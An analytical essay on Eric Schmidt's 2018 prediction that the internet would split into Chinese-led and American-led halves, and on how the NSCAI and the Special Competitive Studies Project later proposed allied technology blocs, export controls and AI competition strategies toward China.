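# Eric Schmidt's prediction of a split internet, and how US national-security commissions framed rival AI blocs

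## What Schmidt predicted in September 2018

Eric Schmidt is an American software engineer and businessman who was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Eric Schmidt*. In September 2018, at a private event in San Francisco, he said that the internet would most likely divide in two, with China leading one half and the United States presumably the other. The remark matters more because he went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. In 2021 the commission urged the United States to organise its allies into a technology coalition. Schmidt then founded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work.

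Schmidt no longer ran Google by the time of the event, but he still had ties to it. Alphabet (2017), Google's parent company, had announced that he would step down as executive chairman in January 2018, become a technical adviser and stay on the board. Google had a stake in the subject. The Next Web's *Ex-Google CEO* (2018) noted that the company was reportedly building a censored search engine to enter the Chinese market, and that some of its employees were protesting.

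### The Great Firewall

The Great Firewall is the English nickname for the laws and equipment the Chinese government uses to control what people in China can reach online. Geremie Barmé and Sang Ye introduced the name in a June 1997 article for the magazine *Wired*, which China Heritage's *The Great Wall* reprints. Its legal basis, State Council Order No. 195, which Premier Li Peng signed on 1 February 1996, required every direct connection to the internet to pass through international gateways belonging to the Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, so the state could filter traffic at a handful of points. By 1997, when at most 150,000 people in China were online, a police engineer had described to the two reporters a keyword system aimed at Tibetan independence, Taiwan, new religions and dissident publications.

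The methods have multiplied since. When someone in China tries to open a foreign page, their computer first looks up the site's numerical address, and the firewall can send back a false one. If the computer already has the right address, equipment at the gateway can discard all traffic to it, or scan the traffic for forbidden words and forge a message that makes both computers close the connection. The firewall can also slow down anything that looks like an encrypted tunnel to a foreign server until the user gives up. Other traffic gets through, and China's network uses the same addresses and protocols as everyone else's.

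By 2015, three years before Schmidt spoke, a separate set of services had grown up behind the filter. Beech (2015), in *The Other Side of the Great Firewall*, described 649 million Chinese users, more than twice the American number, living in "a parallel universe". They searched with Baidu, shopped on Taobao and sent messages on WeChat, but could not reach Google, Facebook, Twitter or YouTube. Beech also described the controls on what they posted. State media counted at least two million censors, rules restricted pseudonyms on social media, and spreading "rumours" in a post that more than 500 people shared could bring three years in jail.

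Schmidt had earlier expected the opposite. *Google's Schmidt Predicts Fall of China's Great Firewall* (Scoblete, 2012) reported an interview in which he said of China, "I believe that ultimately censorship fails." In November 2013 he told an audience at Johns Hopkins University that there was a real chance of eliminating censorship within a decade, a forecast The Register (2013) greeted with some derision. He had changed his mind by 2018, and the earlier forecast proved badly wrong, as the firewall was still in place when the decade ended in November 2023.

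### The question and the answer

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Schmidt for a live episode of his podcast, recorded for the venture capital firm Village Global. The full transcript is in Conversations with Tyler's *Eric Schmidt on the Life-Changing Magic of Systematizing, Scaling, and Saying “Thanks”* (2018). Cowen first asked for the chance that the internet "simply fragments globally over, say, the next 20 years", and mentioned the Great Firewall and European regulation. Before Schmidt could reply, Cowen rephrased the question, asking for the chance that in "10, 15 years, we just have three or four separate Internets".

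Schmidt thought the internet was less likely to splinter into three or four parts than to undergo "a bifurcation into a Chinese-led Internet and a non-Chinese-led Internet", with the second "presumably led by America".

There is no date anywhere in his answer. The year 2028, which has stuck to the prediction ever since, goes back to a report by the broadcaster CNBC. CircleID's *Internet Will Split Into Chinese-Led and US-Led Versions Within the Next Decade* credited CNBC and wrote "by 2028"; Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt, ex-Google CEO, sees US, China internet split* credited CNBC too and wrote "within 10 years". Ten years is the near end of Cowen's second range. The Next Web kept the whole range, 10 to 15 years, and that is the fairer reading: it puts the deadline between 2028 and 2033. Anyone who prefers Cowen's first horizon gets 2038. On none of these readings had the time run out by December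 2026. (Even the day of the event is uncertain. Conversations with Tyler dates the recording to 21 September, a Friday, while CNBC placed the event on the Wednesday evening, which would make it the 19th.)

The press also changed the wording slightly. In the version that circulated, the second half became "a non-Chinese internet led by America", which dropped Schmidt's "presumably" and with it his doubt about who would lead. His own phrase, "non-Chinese-led", could include Europe, India and Japan without any of them taking direction from Washington. Schmidt had also said that "those countries", meaning the members of one particular Chinese programme, might take on Chinese infrastructure. CircleID changed this to "[many] countries", which removed the reference to the programme.

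Schmidt did not give a probability, although Cowen asked twice for "the chance". He called bifurcation the "most likely scenario", ranking it above splintering, but he could still have meant a probability below 50%. He also never said how likely he thought the internet was to stay in one piece.

### From Chinese companies to the Belt and Road

Schmidt gave his reasons for the prediction in a few sentences, starting with what he had just seen in China. He called the scale of the companies, services and wealth there "phenomenal", and said the internet made up a larger share of China's economy than of America's. "Globalization means they get to play too," he said, and he expected China to lead the world in some products and services. He saw "a real danger" that a different kind of government leadership, with censorship, controls and limits, would arrive along with those products. He also thought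 it "perfectly possible" that the "sort of 60-ish countries" in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, would take on China's internet infrastructure as well, "with some loss of freedom".

Schmidt became less confident as his argument went on. He stated the first step as fact, expected the second, and presented the third as a danger and the fourth as a possibility. It's hard to see how an argument whose last step is only possible supports a conclusion that is "most likely". He was speaking in response to an unscripted question, so it would be unfair to hold his answer to the standard of a paper. Still, he was least sure of the part of the argument that extends beyond China's borders.

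Evidence supported the export step in 2018. When Beech wrote, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, already earned more than 65% of its revenue abroad, in Europe as well as in poorer countries. Tencent claimed over 100 million WeChat users outside China.

The claim that Chinese products bring Chinese controls with them is shakier, because the maker of the equipment does not determine who censors with it. European countries bought Huawei's equipment and did not build a Great Firewall. China also had foreign help in building its own filter. In the 1997 article that China Heritage reprints, Sun Microsystems (where Schmidt had once worked), Cisco Systems and Bay Networks were competing to supply the equipment. Ryan Budish, then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, made a remark to Beech about foreign companies adapting to Chinese rules that better supports Schmidt's worry.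 Once a company has paid to build the capacity to censor, it can use that capacity elsewhere, and other governments will ask why they can't have it too. The same applies to Chinese companies, which had to build it from the start.

Schmidt told Cowen that he had written about all this before, under the name "balkanization". He did so in *The New Digital Age* (2013), written with Jared Cohen, a former State Department adviser who ran Google's in-house think tank. Its forecast was rather different from the one he gave Cowen: the internet would splinter country by country. According to *The New Digital Age by Jared Cohen and Eric Schmidt* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, government filtering would produce a "Russian Internet", an "American Internet" and so on, each with its own national character. People would need virtual visas to move between them, and some dissidents would seek physical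 asylum abroad to use a freer internet.

But the book also contained an early version of Schmidt's later view. Notes on its third chapter by the blogger mguhlin, in *MyNotes*, record a passage on superpowers building spheres of online influence around their own protocols and products, until client states depend on infrastructure that only the superpower builds and controls. By 2018, Schmidt had come to think such spheres were more likely than many national internets.

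### Four early readings

People who heard the remark in 2018 disagreed about what it meant. About a week after the event, Kevin Allison, a senior editor at GZERO Media, suggested three possible meanings. It could describe a geographical split, which he thought had in many ways already happened, with around 800 million people behind the Great Firewall. It could describe a political dispute over whether states or companies and users should run the network. Or it could describe two technology spheres of influence, in which Chinese networks and technical standards spread through Belt and Road projects, followed by Chinese policing of the internet. The third reading is closest to Schmidt's own argument.

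In October the New York Times editorial board took up his comments in *There May Soon Be Three Internets. America’s Won’t Necessarily Be the Best*. It added a European sphere to Schmidt's two, on the grounds that Europe, America and China were each producing rules that had begun to conflict. The European rules were chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had come into force that May. The idea of three spheres has lasted, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* describes three "digital empires", with the American one driven by markets, the Chinese by the state and the European by rights.

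A network engineer in Switzerland answered the editorial with a blog post, *Internet Balkanization is here already, Mr. Schmidt* (2018). The engineer wrote that China had its own internet, that Iran was trying to build one, and that the *Los Angeles Times* site would no longer open. The newspaper had blocked most European readers rather than comply with the GDPR, though a commenter replied that the site loaded fine from Switzerland. The European case differed from those of China and Iran because the newspaper had chosen to withdraw and could reverse that decision.

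In *Plenipot 2018*, a post on the blog of the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, Yamout (2018) rejected the premise that the internet was failing. Yamout argued that no single power can control the internet because it is a network of networks with no centre, and each network that joins becomes part of it.

### Three tests

These readings can all sound right at once because they are about different things. Pulling them apart gives three tests for Schmidt's prediction:

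- (a) China's own internet is separate. People there use different services, behind a state filter.
- (b) Third countries move to Chinese systems and adopt Chinese-style controls.
- (c) The two systems stop working together, so that devices, services or networks on one side can no longer connect with those on the other.

Schmidt must have meant more than (a), because that test was met long before September 2018. He spoke of a "Chinese-led" internet, which implies that others would follow China, and everything he said about exports and the Belt and Road was an argument that they would. If he had meant only (a), he would have been describing the previous twenty years, and the engineer's complaint that he was announcing old news would be fair.

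The central prediction is (b), which requires a country to adopt both Chinese equipment and Chinese-style controls. A country that buys Chinese routers but leaves its citizens' internet open hasn't joined a Chinese-led internet, and neither has one that censors with American or domestic equipment. "Chinese-style controls" here means measures like those Beijing was already using, such as filtering at the border, making companies censor their users, tying accounts to real names and punishing people for what they post.

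Schmidt's remarks give less support for (c). He said nothing about incompatible protocols or cut cables. The test comes from his use of the word "internet", since two internets that exchange traffic freely are hard to tell apart from one internet with two big suppliers. The internet was then a long way from such a split. Two years earlier, Drake, Cerf and Kleinwachter (2016) had judged it "stable and generally open and secure in its foundations" in *Internet Fragmentation An Overview*, and Vint Cerf had helped to design those foundations. Someone who thinks Schmidt was talking only about influence could reasonably drop (c) and score him on (b) alone. Fulfilling only (b) would produce two spheres of influence on a shared network, while fulfilling only (c) would leave China cut off by itself, which is nearly the reverse of what he feared.

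Splintering would mean that governments build their own closed systems and follow neither Beijing nor Washington. Russia and Iran are the obvious candidates. OpenCanada describes Moscow blocking WhatsApp and Telegram in 2026 to push Russians towards a state-backed app called Max, and Tehran replacing the global internet with a domestic network. A few such cases would be exceptions to a two-way split, but a dozen with no common supplier would mean that Cowen's "three or four" was too low. Regulatory differences like Europe's are weaker evidence of splintering, since the same services can keep running under several sets of rules.

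The internet could remain whole even if Chinese companies did well. Chinese phones, apps and network equipment might sell everywhere, and China might keep filtering at home, while most countries bought from both sides and their networks still connected. Schmidt would then have been right that Chinese companies would succeed, but wrong that the internet would split.

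## The National Security Commission on AI and its call for an allied coalition, 2018 to 2021

In August 2018, the month before Schmidt's conversation with Cowen, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. The commission was independent and received administrative help from the Defense Department, according to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. Its job was to work out how the United States should develop AI for its national security.

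Schmidt became the commission's chair in 2019. Robert Work, the vice chair, had set up Project Maven, the Pentagon's first AI programme, when he was deputy secretary of defense. Several of the other 13 commissioners worked for companies that sold computing to the government. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division.

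The final report came out in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work summarized its message: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. They asked for $40 billion for research and perhaps $35 billion to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States. They called the contest with China "a values competition" and said the United States would need its allies to win it.

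### From a "coalition of coalitions" to a single one

The commission's plan for those allies changed during its work. In its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), the commission reviewed nearly thirty existing bodies that dealt with AI in some way. They ranged from NATO and the G7 to new ventures such as the D10, a British proposal for ten democracies to find alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment. None covered everything the commission cared about, so it recommended a "coalition of coalitions", in which the State Department would judge what each group did well, back the most promising and steer them towards AI. This would credit allies for what they had already started and avoid the delays of setting up something new.

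In its next recommendation, the commission asked the president to found a new Digital Coalition of democratic states and companies, beginning with a summit in Washington, because no existing forum had the right members for a joint response to authoritarian governments. The two recommendations are in tension, although the Digital Coalition was also meant to coordinate the older groups. The final report renamed the single coalition and gave it the leading place.

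Something like Schmidt's forecast also appears in a footnote in the interim report. The footnote is about technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. China had signed 85 agreements on standards with 49 countries and regions. The commission described a long-term fear of "a bifurcation of technological spheres" if some countries chose Chinese standards and others chose international ones. That is closer to test (c), two systems that stop working together, than anything Schmidt told Cowen.

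### What chapter 15 proposed

*A Favorable International Technology Order*, chapter 15 of the commission's final report, divided "the authoritarian challenge" into five parts. Chinese companies were competing with American and other Western ones for world markets. China was gaining leverage over countries that relied on its technology. Authoritarian governments could use readily available digital tools to tighten their control, and elected governments might be tempted to misuse them. All this threatened the unity of the democratic allies, who together could still shape the world's technology rules. The commission also worried that allies with incompatible digital systems would find it harder to fight together.

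Schmidt had sketched most of this argument for Cowen, but the commission was firmer about the spread of Chinese-style controls. It wrote that Chinese companies had bolstered autocratic regimes by supplying surveillance and "smart city" technology to hundreds of cities, particularly in developing countries. The number of cities shows how far the equipment had spread, but it is weaker evidence that the equipment changed how anyone governed, since governments that buy surveillance systems may already have been repressive.

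The commission's answer was an Emerging Technology Coalition of "like-minded nations", which could begin inside a larger summit of democracies or stand alone. Its members would align their policies in seven areas:

- standards and norms that support democratic values
- joint research on AI and digital infrastructure
- democracy and human rights, including work against censorship, disinformation, human trafficking and abusive surveillance
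- data-sharing, through legal agreements and privacy-protecting technology
- the promotion and protection of innovation, through export controls, investment screening, supply chains, trade policy and intellectual property
- talent, through exchanges, joint training and common qualifications
- an International Digital Democracy Initiative

The list no longer included defence, which had come first in a similar list in the interim report. Of the seven items, the one on innovation would do the most to exclude a rival. Export controls keep goods from a rival and investment screening keeps out its money, so countries that coordinate both have begun to separate their economies from China's. They could do most of the other things on the list without excluding anyone.

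The International Digital Democracy Initiative was the commission's proposed alternative to Chinese-built infrastructure. Members would coordinate their foreign aid and use it to attract private investment, so that other countries could afford open and secure networks. The commission cited a forecast that the world needed $8.9 trillion of investment in telecommunications over about 20 years and was on course to fall $1 trillion short. A government with no affordable alternative will probably take the Chinese offer, whatever it thinks of Beijing. The proposal therefore dealt with the Belt and Road more directly than the rest of the chapter did.

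The Multilateral AI Research Institute was to be a physical centre in the United States. The National Science Foundation would be its main partner, and the US government would pay the start-up costs. Scientists from allied countries would work there on privacy-preserving AI under agreed rules on research integrity. The centre would also join a network of similar institutes abroad.

The commission also wanted to reorganise the State Department. Nobody there was clearly in charge of emerging technology, and allies regularly said they did not know which official to approach about AI or 5G. It proposed an International Science and Technology Strategy to coordinate all these efforts across the government.

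### How far to separate from China

In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, chapter 9 of its report, the commission recommended "targeted disentanglement" from China in key sectors as "just one element" of the American approach. It argued that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". According to the *Draft Final Report* (2021), a broad decoupling would deprive American universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, and access to markets and capital.

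The commission also wanted a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021), the action plan for the chapter of the same name, sets out the details. The two governments would exchange staff and data on problems such as climate change and public health, and would have a forum for complaints about supply chains or intellectual property. A separate Strategic Security Dialogue would cover AI weapons, to keep that subject separate from other disputes. China had resisted American attempts at such a dialogue for nearly a decade.

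Chips are the clearest example of how "targeted" measures can have broad effects. Schmidt told the press that the United States should stay "two generations ahead of China" in semiconductors. The commission recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines. This would restrict a single sector, but every AI model runs on chips, so it would affect all the technology built on them.

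### "Asymmetric Competition"

Schmidt also worked on these questions outside the commission. In July 2020 he and Jared Cohen, his co-author on *The New Digital Age*, gathered an informal China Strategy Group. Its paper, "Asymmetric Competition", was circulating in the new Biden administration by January 2021, when Axios' *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021) reported on a copy. The 15 participants, who wrote in their private capacities, included Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, and Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

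Schmidt had used the word "bifurcation" for a forecast, but this paper came close to recommending it. "Some degree of disentangling is both inevitable and preferable," the group wrote. It added that trends in both countries, and many of the tools available to Washington, "inherently and necessarily push toward some degree of bifurcation". According to Axios, the group reasoned that the alternative to a split was a world in which China's undemocratic norms had won. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reported that the group thought a certain degree of bifurcation would serve American interests. In 2018 Schmidt had feared that a split would help Chinese controls spread, but his group now saw a partial split as protection against them.

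The paper also proposed the T-12, an informal forum of leading democracies with no secretariat or defence pact. The Geneva Observer's *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance* quoted the shortlist of 13 countries: the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea, Finland and Sweden, with India, Israel and Australia as "logical candidates". A senior Western diplomat feared that the T-12 would "totally lack legitimacy" if it became anything more than informal.

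A more divisive idea was the "multilateral trust zone", an area in which countries could safely integrate their technology. The Geneva Observer thought such zones might exclude any country that used Huawei's equipment. Such a strict rule would push the world towards meeting test (c), because a country's choice of network supplier would determine which partners it could connect with.

Schmidt later linked the forecast to this work in his foreword to *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (Bateman 2022), a study by a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. He recalled his 2018 remark, called it already "halfway true", and described the commission and the China Strategy Group as part of his response to China's rise. But the group's paper can't simply be the source of the commission's plan, because the commission had proposed its Digital Coalition in October 2020, three months before the paper surfaced.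 Britain had proposed the D10 that spring, and Joe Biden was promising a summit of democracies in his election campaign. The idea was already common in Washington, and Schmidt was one of several people promoting it.

### Would the plan cause the split?

The Emerging Technology Coalition was a plan to build a bloc with formal membership and shared rules under American leadership, whereas Schmidt had forecast that blocs would form. If the plan had succeeded, it would have deliberately created the American-led half of the split he predicted. But it would also have kept third countries away from Chinese systems, so his prediction would have failed test (b).

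One objection is that such a plan helps cause the division it is meant to manage. IE University in Madrid published a warning to democracies about the dangers of their own "bloc building", since problems such as climate change and pandemics need global norms. Bateman described how American restrictions on Chinese technology could lead to a "chaotic, runaway decoupling" that the United States can't control. Beijing may respond by widening its own trade barriers. Foreign governments and companies that expect further restrictions may cut their ties first, on their own terms, while advocates of tougher measures gain influence in Washington. Bateman was criticizing American policy in general, and the middle course he recommended was close to the commission's.

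GZERO Media's *GZERO Summit on geotech* reported that at the 2020 event, Hiroshi Kajiyama, the economy minister of Japan, a US ally, described the coming "digital protectionism" as a huge threat to his country. Schmidt took a calmer view at the same event, calling the rivalry a "stable tension".

Fontaine replied to the objection in October 2020, at an event recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). He granted that some people would think an openly democratic club provocative to autocracies, but said the stakes were too high to delay the work. His argument accepts the provocation as worthwhile without estimating how much harm it might do. The commission gave a better reply in chapter 9, where it limited separation to key sectors and kept a channel to Beijing open. But this reply relied on officials whom the commission did not control to ensure that disentanglement was "applied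 judiciously". Bateman pointed out that American law gives those officials vast discretion, since they need only invoke "national security", an elastic phrase.

The objection is also limited because the plan could at most speed up a separation that was already happening. The Great Firewall was more than twenty years old by 2021, and Bateman traced the American turn against Chinese technology to Barack Obama's second term, before the commission existed.

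### Schmidt's financial interest

Critics also pointed to Schmidt's financial interests. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and funds he had backed had invested in dozens of AI companies while he chaired the commission. During that time he was recommending that the government spend far more on AI, and he and Work wrote that they envisioned "hundreds of billions in federal spending" in the coming years. The coalition could also benefit business, because every country that turned down Chinese equipment would need another supplier. Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation, funded the CNAS project on a technology alliance and supported the editorial production of Bateman's report.

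In the commission's defence, Congress had set it up as a panel of outside experts, and CNBC found no sign that Schmidt had broken any ethics rules. Schmidt and Work stressed that the commission was bipartisan and had reached consensus. They also presented its business experience as an advantage, saying that the executives knew large institutions could adopt AI and so were frustrated by the government's slow progress. But the consensus is not very reassuring, because several of the other members worked for companies that stood to gain from the same spending. The grants did not produce agreement. Bateman argued that people may overestimate the military importance of AI, and Schmidt wrote in the foreword that he would bet against that view.

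Self-interest explains the spending proposals better than the China proposals. Export controls cost American chip companies sales, and a technology investor has good reasons to want the Chinese market open. The warning against broad decoupling fits those reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge that Schmidt was promoting a split for profit.

### What became of the proposals by January 2025

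By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the government had largely carried out the reform of the State Department. Most of the other proposals had become looser or narrower.

| Proposal | Outcome | What existed by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Coalition | Built in another form | Smaller groups, including the US-EU Trade and Technology Council and a technology working group with Australia, India and Japan (both 2021) |
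| International Digital Democracy Initiative | Built in another form | A G7 infrastructure partnership (2022), which covered energy and transport as well as digital networks, and separate American aid programmes |
| Multilateral AI Research Institute | Dropped | No such institute |
| State Department reform | Built | A Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (2022) and a special envoy for critical and emerging technology (2023) |
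| International Science and Technology Strategy | Built in another form | A State Department strategy for cyberspace and digital policy (2024) |
| US-China science and technology dialogue | Built in another form | One round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 |

The coalition lost its most likely starting point early. The commission had suggested launching it at a summit of democracies, and Biden held one in December 2021. But a month earlier, Brookings' *Can Biden Rally the Powerful Democracies?* (2021) had observed that the summit had shrunk from the centrepiece of his democracy strategy to "simply one plank". Stanford HAI (2022), a university AI institute, was still arguing for the proposed research institute in May 2022, and the Atlantic Council's *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance* (2022) was still calling for an alliance much like the coalition that July.

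More appeals for allied cooperation followed in late 2024. The Global Tech Security Commission (2024), a separate body based at Purdue University, aimed to devise another blueprint for cooperation among free societies. In December, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the United States "must now start working very hard with allies" on the most advanced AI. The colleagues were Schmidt and Jason Matheny, who had called for a coalition nearly four years earlier as members of the National Security Commission on AI.

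Disagreement among the allies is one likely reason for the failure. The commission had noted in 2020 that the D10 countries disagreed about 5G and that the European Union wanted its own "technological sovereignty." At the CNAS event, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned that a group chosen for technological capacity could draw individual countries away from the EU and weaken it. Smaller groups let Washington work with each partner on whatever they could agree on. The Biden administration therefore ended up with something close to the "coalition of coalitions" of October 2020. A single American-led framework, Pax Silica, did not appear until December 2025.

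## The Special Competitive Studies Project and Schmidt's later views, 2021 to 2026

The National Security Commission on AI closed at the start of October 2021, and within days Schmidt launched a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). According to SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), it would recommend ways to keep America competitive as AI and other technologies reshaped security, the economy and society. Many of the commission's senior staff joined SCSP. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became chief executive, and SCSP lists former commission employees as its chief operating officer, chief of staff, legal director and vice president for communications. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, joined the board.

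SCSP has no mandate from Congress. Schmidt (2023) described it as a charitable organisation in *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form he filed before testifying to a House committee, and he has financed it through his family's philanthropy. The commission had a legal duty to report, a fixed end date and an obligation to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opens the meetings and records of official advisory bodies to the public. SCSP chooses its own subjects, can meet in private and will last as long as it has funding. Its expert advisers, past and present, include the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Reid Hoffman, so the earlier questions about commissioners' business interests also apply to SCSP, which is subject to fewer disclosure rules that could help answer them.

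Schmidt still appears to be SCSP's chair. The Chinese technology news site ITHome called him the former chair in June 2026, in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源*, but the Aspen Security Forum still listed him as chair that July.

### Matching China's scale

SCSP released its first big report, "Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness", on 12 September 2022. Schmidt and Work discussed it with reporters that day at an event recorded in Cyber Media Forum's *Dr. Eric Schmidt, chair of the Board of Advisors, and Robert Work* (2022). The fourth chapter, *Remaking U.S. Global Leadership in the Age of Technology Competition*, deals with allies and argues mainly that size matters. Digital networks become more useful as more people join, and switching suppliers is expensive, so the first supplier tends to keep its customers. China was offering 5G, cloud computing, payment systems and surveillance equipment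 as one package with financing. SCSP concluded that neither the United States nor any single ally could match this alone.

At least 16 countries had signed agreements to cooperate on China's "Digital Silk Road", and dozens were using Chinese digital infrastructure. Those numbers don't show that the countries were unable to switch suppliers. The chapter's own notes cite decisions by Australia, Britain and Canada to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks, although rich countries can afford to change supplier more easily than poor ones.

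SCSP proposed a "DemTech Alliance" of leading democracies to coordinate rules and investment, and a "DemTech Bank" to pool their money for digital infrastructure abroad. It also wanted Washington to count it as a win when an allied company succeeded, such as when an ally's 5G supplier beat a Chinese one to a contract, even if no American company benefited. This was a larger commercial concession to allies than anything in the commission's chapter on them, because it meant putting some American companies' sales second.

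The chapter treated "increasing bifurcation" between the United States and China as a fact that diplomats had to manage. Four years after Schmidt's forecast, his own organisation, SCSP, was planning on the assumption that the two countries were separating. But SCSP also wrote about "swing states", which did not want to be locked in to either side's technology or ideology, and it thought most countries were like this. If so, the United States and China could separate without the rest of the world joining either side, which is a difficulty for the 2018 forecast.

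To win over the swing states, SCSP advised "toning down the rhetoric around 'democracy' and values" and offering them something practical. Talk of freedom from former colonial powers went down badly in much of the world, it reasoned, and China was often the leading trading partner. (A "DemTech Alliance" was perhaps not the ideal name for this approach.)

### The 2025 scorecard

SCSP's *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), published that January for the incoming Trump administration, compared the two countries in 12 technologies. For each one, SCSP judged who was ahead, which way the competition was moving and how confident it was. It tried to base the verdicts on technology already in use, and treated indirect signs such as numbers of research papers as secondary. Overall it gave the United States five leads and China four, and called three contests open. These were the verdicts closest to Schmidt's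 forecast:

| Technology | Verdict (confidence) | Direction (confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |
| Semiconductors | US lead (high) | US lead (moderate) |
| 5G networks | Chinese lead (high) | China (high) |
| Low-orbit satellite networks | Contested (moderate) | United States (moderate) |
| Internet platforms | US lead (moderate) | Contested (moderate) |

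SCSP based its chip verdict largely on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the finest circuits, because China could not obtain the machines. It added that weak enforcement had made American export controls less effective and that Beijing now treated technical progress in chipmaking as a state secret, so the "high" confidence is a little surprising. In AI, American private investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's, but Chinese companies had built open models that rivalled American ones.

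Some of the grading was loose. The summary listed AI among the fields where America "maintains leadership", while the AI section described the contest as open. The 5G section listed about 100,000 US base stations and a rate of 77 per 100,000 residents, but with a population of some 340 million, the rate would be about 30. China leads in 5G despite this error, but the scorecard is better read as informed judgment than as measurement.

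The section on internet platforms contained the best evidence for a technical split. In November 2024 Huawei launched its first phones able to run an operating system written without Android, Google's open-source system. The phones could still run Android apps through an emulator, and SCSP thought the system was far from threatening Apple or Google.

### A ladder of allies

In early 2025, SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners*, subtitled "Organizing the World for American Prosperity", proposed ranking allies by what they could contribute and how well they could keep secrets. The main goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Japan could contribute more than 20 gigawatts of idle nuclear capacity to power data centres, and Canada could contribute hydropower.

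The most capable and secure partners would develop sensitive technology together, on the model of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Friendly countries with weaker security would get "AGI for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. They could use AI for medicine, farming or running a power grid, but would not receive the underlying models. In return they would help with non-proliferation, on terms "yet to be determined". Other partners could work on less sensitive technology, perhaps alongside mining deals, and move up a tier as they improved. A Strategic Competition Bank, open only to allies, would pay for digital infrastructure.

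The memorandum gave reasons for wanting allies but little evidence that they would accept these terms. A country on a lower rung would depend on American systems it could not inspect or copy, and SCSP objected to the same kind of dependence when China was the supplier.

Comparing the texts confirms a gradual shift away from democratic values. In 2021 the commission made democracy and human rights one of its coalition's seven areas of work. The 2022 chapter kept "digital freedom" as its first objective but advised American diplomats to talk less about democracy. The 2025 memorandum does not use the word "democracy", and by then the "DemTech Bank" had become the Strategic Competition Bank, with much the same function. Some of this may be tact towards a new president, but SCSP's advice to diplomats came more than two years before he took office. SCSP also kept its references to freedom and liberty.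 Its interest in exports wasn't new, since in 2022 it already wanted to sell other countries complete packages of infrastructure, apps and services.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a standing body that Congress created in 2000, took a more national approach than SCSP. The leading recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, supported by long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. SCSP also put AGI first, but it wanted to organise allies around the work. Schmidt himself argued against an AGI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They thought China would be more likely to sabotage such a project than to let it succeed.

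### Data centres and distillation

In May 2025 SCSP and Strider Technologies, a company that sells intelligence about foreign states to businesses and governments, published a report on Chinese AI infrastructure. AFCEA, an American defence-technology association, wrote in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. That total includes centres that were only planned, and it doesn't show how many good chips the working ones contained. The SCSP and Strider report recommended restricting companies that build security-relevant AI infrastructure, pressuring China through its dependence on foreign software, and working with other countries to monitor and counter its expansion. It also urged companies to monitor Chinese activity, which is a service Strider sells.

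Bajraktari called the contest a "zero-sum game" in which whoever came first would "set the rules of the road" for everyone else. He thought Beijing saw it the same way.

In its October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP complained that Chinese companies had distilled American models through fake accounts and relay services that hid who was asking. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers use it routinely, often on their own models. The American company Anthropic attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese firms, and 28.8 million of them to operators linked to Alibaba.

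SCSP acknowledged that these are one company's allegations against its competitors. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests of AI models, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. SCSP also wrote that such data cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of genuine Chinese engineering. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, and a later comparison of two leading models put it at 5.

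If Chinese laboratories do rely a good deal on distilling American models, the two countries' AI industries are less separate than their politics suggest, because the laboratories need access to those models to train on their answers.

### Schmidt changes his estimate

Schmidt once estimated that China was one to two years behind the United States in AI. By 2026 he was saying about six months, but his first reported use of that figure is hard to date. On 25 June 2026 ITHome reported on a video of him spreading on Chinese social media, and placed it at SCSP's second AI expo, in May 2026. SCSP held its first expo in May 2024 and its second in June 2025, so ITHome has either the expo's number or its year wrong. June 2025 is quite plausible because Schmidt was discussing DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled American investors that January.

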